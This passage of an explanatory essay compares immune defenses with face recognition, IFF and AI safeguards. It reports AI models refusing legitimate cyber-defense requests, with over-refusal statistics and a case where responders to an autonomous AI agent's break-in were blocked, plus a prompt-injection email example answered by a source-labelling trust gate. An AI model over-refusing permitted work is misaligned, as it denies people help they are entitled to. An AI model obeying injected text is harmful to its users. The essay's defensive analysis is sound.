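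The table gives the percentage of these searches that returned at least one wrong candidate. The last row comes from separate searches in which the volunteer's own picture was present.

| | Threshold 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.4 |
| White women | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 14.9 |
| Asian men | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.3 | 38.6 |
| Asian women | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 48.0 |
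| Black men | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 26.8 |
| Black women | 0.0 | 1.2 | 9.9 | 71.6 |
| All volunteers | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 32.6 |
| *Right person found, all volunteers* | 91.9 | 97.4 | 99.0 | 99.8 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was 0.04 percent for White volunteers, 4.0 percent for Asian volunteers and 5.5 percent for Black volunteers. It was 5.2 percent for people in their twenties and 0.1 percent for those aged 42 and over.

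The differences are much too large to be chance, but the ratios are imprecise. NPL reports a standard error for the White rate as large as the rate itself, as one would expect if a single White volunteer had produced all the false matches in that group. One such volunteer more or fewer would change the ratios greatly. It is safer to say that false matches at this setting were common for Black women and very rare for White people of either sex.

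The risk falls on people in the database who resemble the person in the search photograph, and most of them belong to the same group as that person. NPL therefore also calculated who the top-ranked false candidates would be if the people in the search photographs had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as the people police arrest. Black women make up about 1 percent of those arrests but, at a threshold of 0.70, would make up 9 percent of the top-ranked false candidates. White men make up 69 percent of the arrests and would make up 29 percent of those candidates. NPL points out that the choice of whom to search for can affect these shares more than the software's bias does.

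Real searches probably produce more false matches than the test did, because the police database is about a hundred times larger than NPL's collection and each extra photograph is another chance of a false match. If those chances were equal and independent, a false-positive rate of 0.2 percent in the test would rise to almost 20 percent against the full database. That assumption is crude, since some faces produce many more false matches than others and the real database has a different mix of people, but the calculation shows how a test on a small collection can make a threshold look safer than it is.

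### What the police and the Home Office did

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the test results came out in December 2025. The chiefs ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order the next month after forces complained of losing leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 percent.

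That fall is hard to interpret, because a possible match may be a false one. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the rate of correct matches by only about 7 percentage points. Either many of the lost leads were worthless, or the pictures police actually use are so much worse than NPL's that correct matches score poorly too, or both. The police could have checked a sample of the lost leads to find out, but the documents Wilding and Boffey describe give only the total. The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell the reporters which threshold was in use.

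The data protection regulator, the ICO, did not know about the bias either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner complained that the office had learned of it only the previous week, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. By November 2025 police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people they have questioned because of a false match.

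The Home Office responded to the test by buying a different algorithm, made by Idemia, and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. Police also reissued their guidance, which requires a trained operator and an investigating officer to examine every match.

NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports how the replacement performed on the same photographs. Across a range of thresholds, the software identified every volunteer correctly and returned no false candidates for any group. Outside that range, results differed between groups. At a much stricter threshold, for example, it found the right person in 97.4 percent of searches for Asian volunteers but 92.5 percent for Black volunteers.

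The system could still make errors in use despite its perfect score on 401 people. The test included 60 Black women, so even with no false matches among them, up to 5 percent of Black women could still produce one. The photographs were also clearer than most CCTV images, and the larger police database will push the error rate up. In its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the Home Office promises to set thresholds using NPL's evidence and other sources. It also promises to monitor the system's fairness in use, which matters more than the perfect score.

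The Home Office expected to have the new algorithm working in 2026. In November of that year, the police inspectorate reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes Guardian coverage. The inspectors also found that police had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, so people who should not be in the database could be falsely matched. The Home Office announced plans that month for a new law and an independent body with power to enforce standards (*New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, 2026).

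The problem goes beyond one product or country. Essex Police paused its live face recognition, which scans passers-by, after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that differences between demographic groups persist in the latest tests by the US standards institute.

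### How far the thymus explains these errors

When a defective AIRE gene keeps the peptides of some organs out of the thymus, as in APS1, the immune system may attack those organs. The negative selection algorithm fails in much the same way if nobody stores examples of a harmless program. The detectors that match the program survive, and it will set them off.

The parallel is much looser for face recognition. The software learns from many photographs which features distinguish one person from another. If it had trained on few photographs of young Black women, it might have learned too little about how their faces differ, and would then give photographs of two different women a high similarity score. This explanation is plausible, but NPL does not say why the error rates differ or what the software trained on.

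A shortage of examples alone also does not easily explain some of the results. The false-positive rate was 9.9 percent for Black women but only 0.4 percent for Black men. At the strictest threshold, the software found the right person more often for Asian volunteers (98 percent) than for White ones (91 percent). Asian faces apparently received higher scores for both right and wrong matches. A shortage of Asian faces in training might produce that pattern, but so might several other things, such as the way the software calculates its scores.

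The errors also differ. A T cell attacks tissue it never learned to spare, whereas face recognition mistakes one person for another. The software would need many people from the affected group in its training data, with several pictures of each, to learn to tell them apart. More faces labeled "harmless" would not help, because harmless people have no distinctive facial features in common.

### Choosing the examples

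An operator can look for these gaps without knowing what caused them. The operator first needs to establish who will pass in front of the system, and in what conditions. A school that installs a gun detector needs pictures of its own students holding phones, umbrellas and bags of chips, taken by its own cameras. NPL's volunteers mostly posed for clear photographs, but the inspectors found police officers searching with pictures that were blurred or contained several faces. The police cannot learn how often those searches go wrong from a test on clear photographs.

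But a sample that matches the population will contain too few members of small groups. If a group makes up one in a thousand of a bank's customers, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of including none of them. The same problem affects testing. To be reasonably sure that a group's false-positive rate is below 1 percent, the bank would need to test about 300 members of the group and find no false positives. A random sample would need about 300,000 customers to include that many, so looking for 300 members of the group directly takes far less work.

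NPL did this. If it had instead chosen its 401 volunteers to match arrest records, about four of them would have been Black women, and with so few it could easily have missed the highest error rate in the study. In Wortel and colleagues' simulations of the thymus, T cells learned more from peptides chosen for their variety than from random ones, which suggests that choosing varied examples helps in training too.

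Oversampling distorts the overall error rate, so the operator has to correct for it afterward. At a threshold of 0.70, the chance that a search returned a false candidate was 34 percent when all groups counted equally, but 13 percent when NPL weighted them by their share of arrests. The lower figure is a better guide to how much work false matches will create for the police, but a poor guide to a Black woman's own risk.

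She would need the false-positive rate for Black women for that. The rate for Black people as a whole, 5.5 percent at a threshold of 0.80, averages very different rates for women and men and is accurate for neither. Where they have enough data, operators should publish false-positive rates for combinations of characteristics at the threshold they actually use, and state that threshold, the number of people tested and the margin of error. NPL's table is of limited help to the public as long as the police keep their threshold secret.

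Even a well-chosen set of examples goes out of date. People buy new phones, companies install new software, and a bank that expands abroad gets customers with unfamiliar spending habits. In Hofmeyr and Forrest's system, detectors expired and were replaced, and the algorithms that need less computation now make it practical to retrain from scratch. But a system that automatically accepts recent behavior as normal can also learn to accept an attack. Someone should check new examples before they go into the training set, particularly those that would teach the system to accept behavior it used to flag. The error rates for each group should then be measured again, because an update that helps most people may make things worse for a few.

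Training on more examples also causes a detector to miss more threats. A detector that has learned to accept "marble" and "garden" also accepts "garble". Forrest and colleagues recognized that someone could defeat their algorithm by assembling a virus from pieces of the protected program. They proposed cutting the data into strings of a different length on each computer, so that a virus built to evade detection on one would probably be caught on another.

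## People who look like attackers, and marks that identify them as friends

Harmless work can look like an attack. A security analyst trying to remove malware and the person writing it may both ask how it survives a restart. An aircraft descending toward its own base can fly much like a missile aimed at a radar on the ground.

More training examples don't solve this. Suppose 100 people send an AI model the same question, and one of them is an attacker. The model can answer everyone or refuse everyone, but it can't single out the attacker from the text. More examples would only improve its estimate of the fraction of senders who are attackers. Face recognition can improve with more photographs because people's faces differ, but identical messages contain no difference to learn. T cells have the same limitation, since they can't tell a viral peptide from an identical human one. The defense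 needs information from outside the message, such as who sent it.

### Defenders who use attackers' words

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models refuse to help people defend computers. The 2,390 prompts came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Of the three models tested, all released in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2 percent and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6 percent.

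| Prompts | Refused (percent) |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2 |
| With offensive vocabulary | 30.5 |
| Without offensive vocabulary | 11.2 |
| Stating authorization | 21.8 |
| Not stating authorization | 11.6 |
| With offensive vocabulary and a statement of authorization | 50.0 |

"Offensive vocabulary" means any of 11 words, including "exploit," "payload" and "shell." A statement of authorization could be "authorized," "our network" or "blue team," the usual name for the defending side.

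Oddly, students who explained themselves were refused more often. Campbell and colleagues suggest that an explanation may mark a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often make them. When the researchers rewrote prompts to remove the claims, the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. The published rates imply that only about 130 prompts contained a claim, so refusals fell from roughly 29 to 18. Models' responses also vary between attempts, so some refused prompts might have succeeded on a second try without rewriting. The 50 percent figure is even less reliable because it seems to be based on about ten prompts.

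The models were probably reacting to more than forbidden words. They apparently refused requests that broadly resembled harmful ones, much as a cross-reactive T cell responds to a range of similar peptides. The researchers trained a program to predict refusals from numerical summaries of each prompt's meaning, and it scored 0.83, where guessing would score 0.5. A program that used only the presence of offensive vocabulary or a claim of authorization scored 0.57.

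The refusal rates are less certain, because a program counted refusals by searching the answers for set phrases. Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and classed 35 percent as refusals, while the program classed 50 percent that way. The paper describes the 200 as a random sample, but both figures are too high for that if the overall rate was 12.2 percent. One of the set phrases is "potentially malicious," which a helpful answer about malware could easily contain. This may have inflated the 34.3 percent refusal rate for malware analysis, and it may explain part of the gap between prompts with and without offensive vocabulary.

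Evidence about newer models is less systematic, but it supports the same conclusion. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. A month earlier, an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). When the company's security team asked commercial AI models to analyze the attack logs, which contained live attack commands, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Claude Fable. The Stack reported Hugging Face's complaint that such safeguards cannot distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker." The team instead analyzed more than 17,000 log entries with GLM 5.2, a Chinese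 model it could run on its own hardware.

### Marks on the body's own cells

The immune system has the same difficulty with infected cells and tumors, which are made largely of the body's own material. Healthy cells carry marks that restrain an attack, which partly solves the problem.

The MHC molecules that display peptides to T cells are one such mark. A virus or a tumor can hide from T cells by removing these molecules from the cell's surface, which leaves T cells nothing to inspect. But natural killer cells can kill cells that lack the molecules, an idea the Swedish immunologist Klas Kärre called "missing self." In the 1980s, he and his colleagues gave mice lymphoma cells that either had normal MHC molecules or had lost most of them. The mice more readily rejected the cells that had lost most of them, and natural killer cells were responsible.

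Natural killer cells usually need more than a missing mark to attack. They have inhibitory receptors, which bind MHC molecules, and activating receptors, many of which bind molecules that appear on stressed or infected cells. They kill when activation outweighs inhibition. Human red blood cells carry almost no MHC molecules of the relevant type, yet natural killer cells do not attack them, apparently because little on their surface triggers the activating receptors. Natural killer cells also adjust to their surroundings. In mice engineered to lack these MHC molecules throughout the body, they become less responsive and do not destroy the animal's tissues.

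CD47, a protein found on nearly all the body's cells, binds a receptor on macrophages, the scavenger cells that engulf microbes and worn-out cells. This makes a macrophage less likely to engulf the cell carrying the protein. When researchers transfused red blood cells without CD47 into normal mice, macrophages quickly removed them.

Many tumors display extra CD47, which helps them avoid being eaten. The mark is genuine, because tumor cells are the body's own cells. Drug companies have tried to treat cancer by blocking CD47, but healthy red blood cells depend on it too, so anemia is a common side effect. Gilead ended its late-stage blood cancer trials of magrolimab, the best-known of these drugs, after the drug failed to improve survival.

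### The Tornado that did not reply

Military aircraft carry an electronic mark called identification friend or foe, or IFF. A radar unit sends a coded radio query, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is harder to interpret because the transponder may have failed.

On the night of March 22, 2003, early in the Iraq War, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, was coming directly at them. Their equipment queried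 it and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

The Patriot's computer classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado matched them as it began its descent. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. An IFF reply from the Tornado would also have prevented the classification.

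Ground crew had tested the Tornado's encrypted IFF signal before takeoff and found it working, but there is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The navigator had checked that the switches were set correctly. The inquiry thought the most likely cause was a power failure that might not have shown in the cockpit. The air force had a procedure for aircraft with broken IFF, but it could not help a crew who did not know that theirs was broken.

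The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, although a power failure might have stopped that signal too. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of what was in the air. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had little practice at spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

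The US investigation found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That makes the case more worrying, because another crew could follow the same rules and make the same mistake. Two such incidents made up 18 percent of Patriot units' engagements during the war, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory.

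The weakness of IFF was known before the war. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which reported that too few aircraft were positively identified in earlier exercises. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the encrypted signal "performed very poorly" in the war, and wondered why nobody had properly fixed a fault that had shown up in so much training.

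The board's figures also show that failing to answer IFF is weak evidence that an object is hostile. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If IFF failed on only one flight in 1,000, there would be 41 silent friendly flights and nine missiles, so about four in five silent objects would be friendly. A silent object would be more likely hostile than friendly only if IFF failed on fewer than about one flight in 4,600. This calculation leaves out everything else that a radar reveals, such as speed and direction, and the decision to fire should depend on that evidence.

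### The ship that could not read the signal

On December 22, 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired missiles at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the ships with drones and missiles, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile.

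TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation, which found that the ship's IFF equipment had failed repeatedly and in several ways during the deployment. The sailors on duty the night of the shootdown did not know it wasn't working. The data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions had also gone down repeatedly.

Other sources of information failed at nearly the same time. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a helicopter landing on the Gettysburg limited the ship's radar coverage, the radar on an early-warning aircraft malfunctioned, and the ship's command center was changing shifts. Sailors believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets therefore appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly," according to Air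 Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but an officer in the strike group's command did not order a halt until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

The investigation found that the ship's captain was wrong to fire given all the information available, even though the equipment was faulty, and the Navy relieved him of command. The public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group as causes. It doesn't mention IFF, but a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected other ships too. TWZ reports that the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the combat system.

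In both cases, the people who relied on IFF did not know that it had failed. A missing reply can mean that the object is hostile, that its transponder is broken or that the equipment sending the query is broken, and an operator needs to know which of these is possible. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry wanted every aircraft to exchange a test query and reply with a controller after takeoff, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. A ship could run a similar test by regularly querying an aircraft that it knows to be friendly. If that aircraft doesn't reply, the display should stop presenting missing replies as evidence that other objects are hostile.

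### Verified accounts for security work

AI companies now issue marks to security professionals. Once a user proves who they are and what work they do, the company relaxes some safeguards on their account. *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* describes OpenAI's identity-based program at the time of that model. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced two levels of access under the name Daybreak. Anthropic expanded its program from one level to three in October.

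| Level of access | Intended work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Organizations, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, for up to 25 users |
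| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, code review | Organizations and individuals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced vulnerability research, testing exploits | Organizations and individuals |

These marks are much harder to fake than a claim like "I'm on the blue team." Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires individuals to show a government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. An organization must give its registration number and confirm that it has certain security controls. Red Team applicants need further evidence, such as professional accreditation or proof of an established security program. Anthropic reviews Specialized applications with the US government.

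The programs probably would have helped Hugging Face. A security architect quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (2026) said that Daybreak Blue fixes the problem Hugging Face's responders had. But the company would have needed to apply before it was attacked. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, which is too slow for a company already under attack.

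A verified user can still be refused, because the safeguards around a model and the model itself can each block a request. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test with requests for advanced techniques such as bypassing a login or building a chain of exploits. Its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 percent of them for ordinary users. Daybreak Blue removes the external safeguards that screen requests, but the rate rose only to 2.0 percent because the model itself had learned to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 percent.

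These percentages can't be compared with those of Campbell and colleagues, because OpenAI chose high-risk requests, many of which it would want to refuse from strangers, whereas the students' requests were defensive. But the percentages do show that removing one filter may make little difference if another part of the system ignores the user's status. Anthropic likewise warns approved users that its safeguards may still block work their level allows.

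A mark can also stop working without its holder noticing, as the Tornado's did. On most of Anthropic's products, approved access does not take effect until an administrator assigns it to the right people. If a Red Team organization on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its user limit, every group in it loses access until the organization is back under the limit. A security team should test its access with a realistic request before an emergency.

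### Labels on messages

A verified account identifies a person, but an AI agent also acts on text from web pages, emails and other software. Some of that text may contain instructions from an attacker. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) proposes labeling every message with its source. It models the label on the MHC molecules that T cells inspect, which it describes as "identity cards."

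There are four labels: user, tool, retrieved document and the agent's own earlier output. The software around the model assigns the label according to the channel through which the message arrived, without considering what the message says. A *trust gate* then compares the label with the level of trust that an action requires. In slightly simplified notation, if *c*(*m*) is the channel through which message *m* arrived, *P* is the level of trust given to that channel and *t* is the minimum for the action, the gate allows the action only when

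*P*(*c*(*m*)) ≥ *t*

Suppose an AI assistant reads an email disguised as a system notice approving the deletion of all files. The software labels the email as a retrieved document, and deletion requires a more trusted source, so the gate blocks the deletion. Rewording the email cannot change this, because the gate's formula does not use the wording. Banu presents this as a theorem about resistance to forgery, which follows almost directly from the assumption that attackers can change a message but not its channel.

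That assumption won't always hold. Banu's default setting trusts tools above every other source, but a tool can pass on text that an attacker wrote. Banu acknowledges that attackers may exploit trusted channels this way. Even a correctly labeled message can confuse the agent about matters the gate does not control.

Labels that identify where text came from could also prevent some false positives. If the attack commands in Hugging Face's request had been labeled as log file contents rather than the user's instructions, a safety classifier could have treated them differently. But an attacker could put a half-finished exploit in a file and ask the model to explain why it fails, so the classifier would still need some information about the person asking.

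### Stolen marks and missing ones

Identity checks make a mark harder to fake, but an attacker can still steal one, and someone who obtained one honestly can misuse it. Anthropic tries to limit theft by requiring organizations to replace their access keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, it will no longer allow long-lived keys for Defense Access. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys.

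Misuse by a genuine holder is closer to a tumor with CD47. No identity check can catch it, because the identity is real. Anthropic keeps data from members of its program by default to look for misuse, and it bans some activities at every level, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. A defense should treat a mark as evidence that its holder is a friend, but should keep scrutinizing the holder.

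Stricter checks exclude more honest people. Someone who works alone cannot get Anthropic's Red Team Access, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. Anthropic's program is also closed to people on its free plan. Cost is the easiest barrier to remove, and *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes subsidized access for teams that protect water systems, power grids and local governments. Even with subsidies, access to the most capable tools may remain limited. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026 and at first offered it only to a small number of approved customers, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026).

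Wider use of marks can hurt honest people who still lack one. Suppose 1,000 honest security workers and 10 attackers ask a model about exploits, so about 1 percent of the people asking are attackers. If 900 of the workers get verified and none of the attackers do, attackers make up about 9 percent of the unverified group. Stricter treatment of that group now looks more reasonable, although the 100 honest people left in it have not changed. Before tightening the rules, an operator should find out how many honest people lack a mark and why.

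A missing mark should not count as proof of hostility. It can justify withholding special privileges, which is roughly what AI companies do when they leave the ordinary safeguards on for unverified users, but it is a poor reason to ban an account, report someone to the police or fire a missile. A defense can also offer people a second way to identify themselves. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors, agreed routes that mark an aircraft as friendly by its position even when its transponder has failed. Missile battery crews would have to know about the routes, though. The Tornado was flying at the published speed and height for a return to base, but those procedures did not account for the Patriot batteries.

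## Requiring signs of harm before responding

A defense can also monitor what happens around a suspect. An unfamiliar program may be a virus or a new payroll system, but if files start to disappear soon after it runs, a virus becomes the more likely explanation. Since 1970, immunologists have proposed several models in which an immune cell attacks only if it recognizes a target and receives a second signal that an attack is justified. The models differ mainly in where the second signal comes from.

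### How one signal became two

In Burnet's theory of self and non-self, recognizing a target was enough to trigger an immune response, because the body had already removed the immune cells that recognized its own tissue. But B cells, which make antibodies, mutate after this removal, and a mutation can make a harmless B cell react to the body.

In 1970, Peter Bretscher and Mel Cohn proposed a model in which a B cell that recognizes its target shuts down unless a helper T cell that responds to the same target activates it with a second signal. This is a safeguard because two cells have to make the same mistake before the body attacks itself. Matzinger points out in *Tolerance, Danger, and the Extended Family* (1994) that the model leaves open how the first helper T cell is activated, since it would need a helper too.

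In the mid-1970s, Lafferty and Cunningham suggested that T cells get their second signal from *antigen-presenting cells*, which collect proteins from their surroundings and display pieces of them. The most important kind are *dendritic cells*. Antigen-presenting cells collect the body's own proteins along with a microbe's and cannot tell them apart, so the model did not explain what prompts them to send the signal.

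In 1989, Charles Janeway proposed that dendritic cells send the second signal only after their receptors detect molecules that are common in microbes but absent from the human body, such as parts of bacterial cell walls. This explained why many vaccines need an adjuvant, an added ingredient that stimulates the immune system. *Artificial Immune Systems* (Greensmith, Whitbrook and Aickelin, 2010) describes adjuvants as neutered bacterial debris, which would supply the missing molecules.

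Matzinger's danger model made damage, rather than microbial patterns, the trigger for an immune response. *The Real Function of the Immune System* defines danger as anything that stresses cells or makes them burst. Cells also die all the time by apoptosis, an orderly self-destruction after which scavenger cells clear away the remains, but this kind of death does not trigger an immune response.

Suppose a virus bursts some skin cells. Nearby dendritic cells become active, pick up both viral proteins and ordinary skin proteins, and carry them to a lymph node. T cells that recognize either kind of protein receive both signals and start to attack. The ones that recognize the virus keep meeting active dendritic cells until the infection is over. T cells that recognize skin spread around the body, kill a few skin cells and return to a resting state. They then die when they meet healthy skin, which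 provides the first signal without the second. Killer T cells make their targets die by apoptosis, so the attack should not activate more dendritic cells.

The danger model therefore predicts some false positives during an infection, which healthy tissue is expected to end. It also accounts well for changes in the body. Matzinger (2002), in *An Innate Sense of Danger*, notes that the immune system does not destroy the new proteins the body makes at puberty or those the breast makes when it begins to produce milk. This is hard to explain if the body learns a fixed list of its own proteins early in life.

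### What each model predicts

*The danger theory* (Pradeu and Cooper, 2012) sets out what three of these models predict for broad categories, such as foreign things that do no damage. The table applies that scheme to four cases and adds Bretscher and Cohn's model, which generally makes the same predictions as Burnet's about foreign things because helper T cells should recognize them too.

| | Self and non-self | Two signals | Microbial patterns | Danger | What happens |
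|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetus | Attack | Attack | No attack | No attack | Normally no attack |
| Gut bacteria | Attack | Attack | Attack | No attack | A controlled response |
| Transplant from another person | Attack | Attack | No attack | Attack, because surgery causes damage | Usually rejection, unless drugs prevent it |
| Vaccine protein without an adjuvant | Response | Response | No response | No response | Often little response |

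Matzinger describes two findings which show that foreignness alone does not explain when the immune system responds. Mice respond to ovalbumin, a foreign protein, and to myelin basic protein, one of their own, if researchers inject either with an adjuvant, but to neither if researchers inject it into the blood without one. Transplanted thyroids, kidneys and ovaries can survive if researchers first remove the donor's antigen-presenting cells, but the recipient rejects the organ when researchers add fresh ones.

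Both findings are good evidence for some kind of second signal, but weaker evidence that damage supplies it. Janeway's model also explains the adjuvant finding, and the transplant finding mostly shows that antigen-presenting cells matter.

### The case against the danger model

Pradeu and Cooper first object that "danger" is poorly defined. Matzinger and her colleagues use danger, damage, stress, injury and abnormal cell death almost interchangeably, although a cell can die abnormally without harming the tissue around it. Allergy shows how the reasoning can become circular. The immune system can respond to pollen even though pollen does no damage, and a defender of the model may reply that it mistakes pollen for something dangerous. But if the immune response is the only evidence of danger, no observation could disprove the model.

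Transplants are harder to explain. If surgical damage causes rejection, patients should also reject grafts of their own skin, but they don't. Matzinger's rules can explain this, because healthy skin should already have eliminated most T cells that recognize it and would soon eliminate the rest. The rules don't obviously explain another of Pradeu and Cooper's examples, in which colonies of *Botryllus schlosseri*, a small sea animal, reject one another when they meet in nature, without any surgery.

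The model also made a clear but wrong prediction about cancer. Matzinger argued that tumors provoke no immune response because they are healthy, growing cells that send no alarm signals. Later research showed that the immune system does respond to tumors and eliminates many of them. A defender could now say that tumors do send alarm signals, but if the model can be made to fit either result, it isn't much help in predicting whether an immune response will occur.

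Some microbial molecules can trigger an immune response with no sign of damage. Pradeu and Cooper take this objection to the danger model from the immunologist Russell Vance. In 2007, Matzinger argued that microbial patterns and the body's own alarm signals belong to a single category. Healthy cells keep some molecules hidden, including DNA, so exposure of these molecules is a sign of damage whether they come from a bacterium or a human cell. The reply is ingenious, but it makes the danger model harder to test against Janeway's model, because the danger model now also covers Janeway's evidence.

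In her 1994 paper, Matzinger called the danger view a perspective rather than a new theory, and said that it was not refutable and did not immediately suggest experiments. Researchers have since made it more testable by looking for the molecules that signal danger. Pradeu and Cooper describe four criteria for accepting a molecule as such a signal: it should work when highly purified, its effect should not come from microbial contamination, it should work at concentrations found in the body, and removing it should weaken the response to dead cells.

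Few candidates had met all four by 2012. Heat shock proteins, which stressed cells make in larger amounts, were once a leading example, but bacterial contamination may explain their effect, and some seem to calm the immune system. Uric acid looked better because injured cells release it, it activates dendritic cells, and removing it weakened some T-cell responses in experiments.

Pradeu and Cooper conclude that the model rightly emphasizes antigen-presenting cells and responses to the body's own molecules, but does not work as a general theory of immunity. Vance (2000), in *Cutting edge commentary*, finds problems with all these views because the immune system evolved piecemeal. Vance's position seems the safest reading of the evidence, since the body apparently responds to some microbial patterns before any damage occurs and to some damage when no microbe is present.

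### Danger signals in a computer

A software designer can use the idea even if the biology is wrong. In *The Danger Theory and Its Application to Artificial Immune Systems*, Aickelin and Cayzer (2002) say they are not arguing for Matzinger's theory, only asking whether it can help build better defenses. The theory is appealing because designers would not have to list everything normal. Unlike the negative selection algorithm, a danger-based system could ignore a new program until something went wrong.

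Aickelin and Cayzer suggest several danger signals, including unusually high or low memory use, inappropriate disk activity, unexpectedly frequent changes to files, and programs that end abnormally. The disappearance of a normal "health" signal could also count. They say that in any design, a signal should appear after only limited damage, and the system's response should not create more danger signals. For example, if locking an account causes a burst of failed logins, the lock could look like an attack.

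The system then has to identify what caused the damage. In the body, dendritic cells collect whatever is physically near the damage, and nearness is a rough guide to cause. Computer programs have no useful physical location, so Aickelin and Cayzer propose other measures of nearness, such as whether two programs started at about the same time or used the same files. These measures can wrongly implicate a harmless program. For example, a backup program that happens to be running when files disappear is near the damage by all of them.

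The following year, *Danger Theory* (Aickelin, Bentley and colleagues, 2003) set out plans for what became the Danger Project. The group, which included an immunology laboratory, wanted to help security staff who received thousands of alerts, many of them false, and ignored most of them. They proposed sorting alerts into two types. "Apoptotic" alerts, named after orderly cell death, would cover actions that may be legitimate but could also prepare for an attack, such as checking which computers on a network respond. "Necrotic" alerts would cover actual damage.

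The system would look for combinations of preparation and damage. An attacker could avoid a rule written for the network tool *ping* by running a similar tool, *traceroute*. A system that treated both as preparation could still connect either one to the damage that followed. An administrator who used the same tools to fix a fault would cause no damage, so should not raise a serious alarm.

### How the dendritic cell algorithm works

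The project's best-known product was the dendritic cell algorithm, which Julie Greensmith and colleagues introduced in 2005. The original had more than ten settings and made many random choices, so it was hard to tell why it worked. *The Deterministic Dendritic Cell Algorithm* (Greensmith and Aickelin, 2010) describes a simpler version without the random choices.

It uses a danger signal, *D*, that rises when something seems wrong, and a safe signal, *S*, that rises when the system seems normal. It also has a population of simulated cells, usually 100, each with its own "lifespan." The algorithm works like this:

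1. Whenever a program makes a request to the operating system, one of the cells records that program's identity.
2. At regular intervals, such as once a second, the algorithm measures *D* and *S*.
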